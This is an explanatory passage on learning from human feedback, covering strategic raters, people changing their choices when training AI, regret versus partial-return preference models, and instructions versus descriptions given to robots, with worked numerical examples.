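One rater who votes to correct the assistant does far more good than one who votes literally, even though the reward model wrongly treats her votes as literal. This pairing of a teacher with a literal learner also did well in Milli and Dragan's ranking. But she succeeds only because she stops correcting at the right moment. If five raters notice the same fault and can't see each other's votes, they teach the assistant that people dislike warnings. If the developer discards the old votes and fits the model to the single rater's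 alone, none of her 42 votes favor the warning, so no finite difference in reward can explain them.

A learner that interpreted her votes as corrections could avoid that mistake. It would infer from them that its estimate was too high, though not by how much.

### Do people answer for the machine's benefit?

Some evidence suggests that people change their choices when a machine is learning from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. (This is Chien-Ju Ho, not the Mark Ho of the teaching experiments.) Participants changed their behaviour to instil habits they wanted an AI system to have. The habit was fairness, according to the title of an earlier paper by Treiman,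 Ho and Kool, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. Each of the five studies had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to a WashU news release, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*.

If such a person turns down $2 out of $10, a literal learner would conclude that she prefers nothing to $2, although she might have taken the money if nobody had been learning from her. However, the game tests how people act when their own choices become training data. A paid rater comparing two paragraphs has no money at stake in each answer and may not think about the system at all.

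People may also have different reasons for changing their choices. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) contrasts an intuitive response driven by social norms with a deliberate attempt to benefit from what the system learns. Only someone making the deliberate attempt resembles the human in a cooperative game, who works out how the robot will respond. A rater who follows a norm may keep adjusting their choices after the system has learned the lesson.

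### Teaching raters to fit the formula

Even a rater who only wants to report her preference may not mean by "better" what the developer assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, consider recordings of a vehicle moving around a grid. It loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The usual formula assumes that people compare the points earned during each recording, which they call the partial return. But people might instead compare how far each recording falls short of the best possible decisions, which is the regret:

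regret = sum over steps of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

V* and Q* are the values of a state and an action when the vehicle acts as well as possible afterwards.

Two recordings each show a vehicle making three moves from the same place. In the first, the vehicle picks up two coins while driving directly away from its destination. In the second, it drives straight towards the destination without reaching it. The first earns −1 and the second −3, so a rater who goes by partial return picks the first 88% of the time. But the first vehicle needs three moves to get back to where it started. Its regret is 4 and the other's is 0, so a rater who goes by regret picks the first only 2% of the time. A learner that assumes the wrong kind of rater would conclude that coins matter far more, or far less, than they do.

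Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues responded by trying to change the rater's behaviour, whereas most researchers would improve the model of the rater. They taught every rater the same scoring rules, so the true reward was known, then tested three ways of getting people to follow one formula or the other.

Showing people each recording's partial return or regret brought their choices significantly closer to the corresponding formula. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward. Training people to work out one of the two quantities themselves, with ten people in each group, also brought their choices significantly closer to its formula. Only the regret training led to better learned rewards, so getting people to follow a formula more closely doesn't guarantee a good inference.

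The training only partly carried over to a new game with different rules. People trained on partial return still followed it there, while those trained on regret showed no significant change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret was too tiring to calculate while also learning a new game. The third method, changing only the wording of the question, had significant effects for some formulas and settings but not others.

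This work doesn't address raters who vote strategically to correct the system, which they can do even if they understand the formula perfectly. It also applies mainly to long sequences of decisions. Most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single step, where the formulas lead to the same predictions. But the work suggests that a vote partly reflects how the developer asked for it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues draw on related work up to 2026 to argue that developers should treat these judgements as survey answers rather than measurements of a stable preference.

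### Instructions and descriptions

A person can use language to give a robot an instruction, such as "take the pavement", or to describe what she cares about, such as "stepping on grass is bad". *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) studies both, together with the machine's autonomy. Autonomy matters because an instruction may be useless once the machine has to choose for itself, as messages about places were in Sumers and colleagues' earlier game.

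Suppose a robot has to cross a garden by the pavement, a lawn or a dirt track. The pavement is worth 0 points. The lawn and the track are short cuts worth 3 points each, but either may be off limits, and crossing it then loses 4 points. The robot gives each short cut an even chance of being off limits, so it expects either to be worth 1 point on average and chooses one of them over the pavement. In fact both are off limits, so each trip over either loses 1 point overall.

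The person can say one sentence. If she says "Take the pavement", a robot that obeys earns 0 points in the first garden. If she says "Grass is off limits", the robot takes the track and loses 1 point. Suppose the robot then crosses *n* other gardens by itself, with no further feedback. Half have a pavement and a lawn, and half have a pavement and a track. The obedient robot treats the instruction as applying only to the first garden and loses 1 point in every later one. The robot that heard the description loses 1 point only in the gardens with a track.

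| | Today | Later gardens | Better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the pavement" | 0 | −n | n is below 2 |
| "Grass is off limits" | −1 | −n/2 | n is above 2 |

With one later garden, the instruction is better. With ten, the robot loses 10 points after the instruction and 6 after the description.

A pragmatic listener can infer more from the instruction. If either short cut had been allowed, a helpful speaker would have told the robot to take it. Her choice of the pavement therefore implies that both are off limits, and the robot loses nothing in any garden. The teacher and learner reason recursively about each other here, as they do with demonstrations.

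The same reasoning can lead the robot to a wrong conclusion from the description. If the speaker mentions only the grass, a pragmatic robot may conclude that the track is allowed, because otherwise her remark would have sent it from one forbidden route to another. But she may not have thought of the track. A literal listener would have remained unsure about it. The pragmatic robot also assumes that she considered every route before she said "Take the pavement", but she can't have ruled out the track if she never noticed it.

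Speakers also have goals besides informing the listener. Ho and Griffiths describe models in which a listener jointly infers what a speaker knows and what she is trying to achieve. Someone who says "Your poem wasn't bad!" may be balancing honesty against kindness, and a listener that expects only information will misjudge what she thinks of the poem. A robot that hears "That's fine, thanks" after a poor delivery likewise needs to consider whether the person is describing the delivery or being polite.
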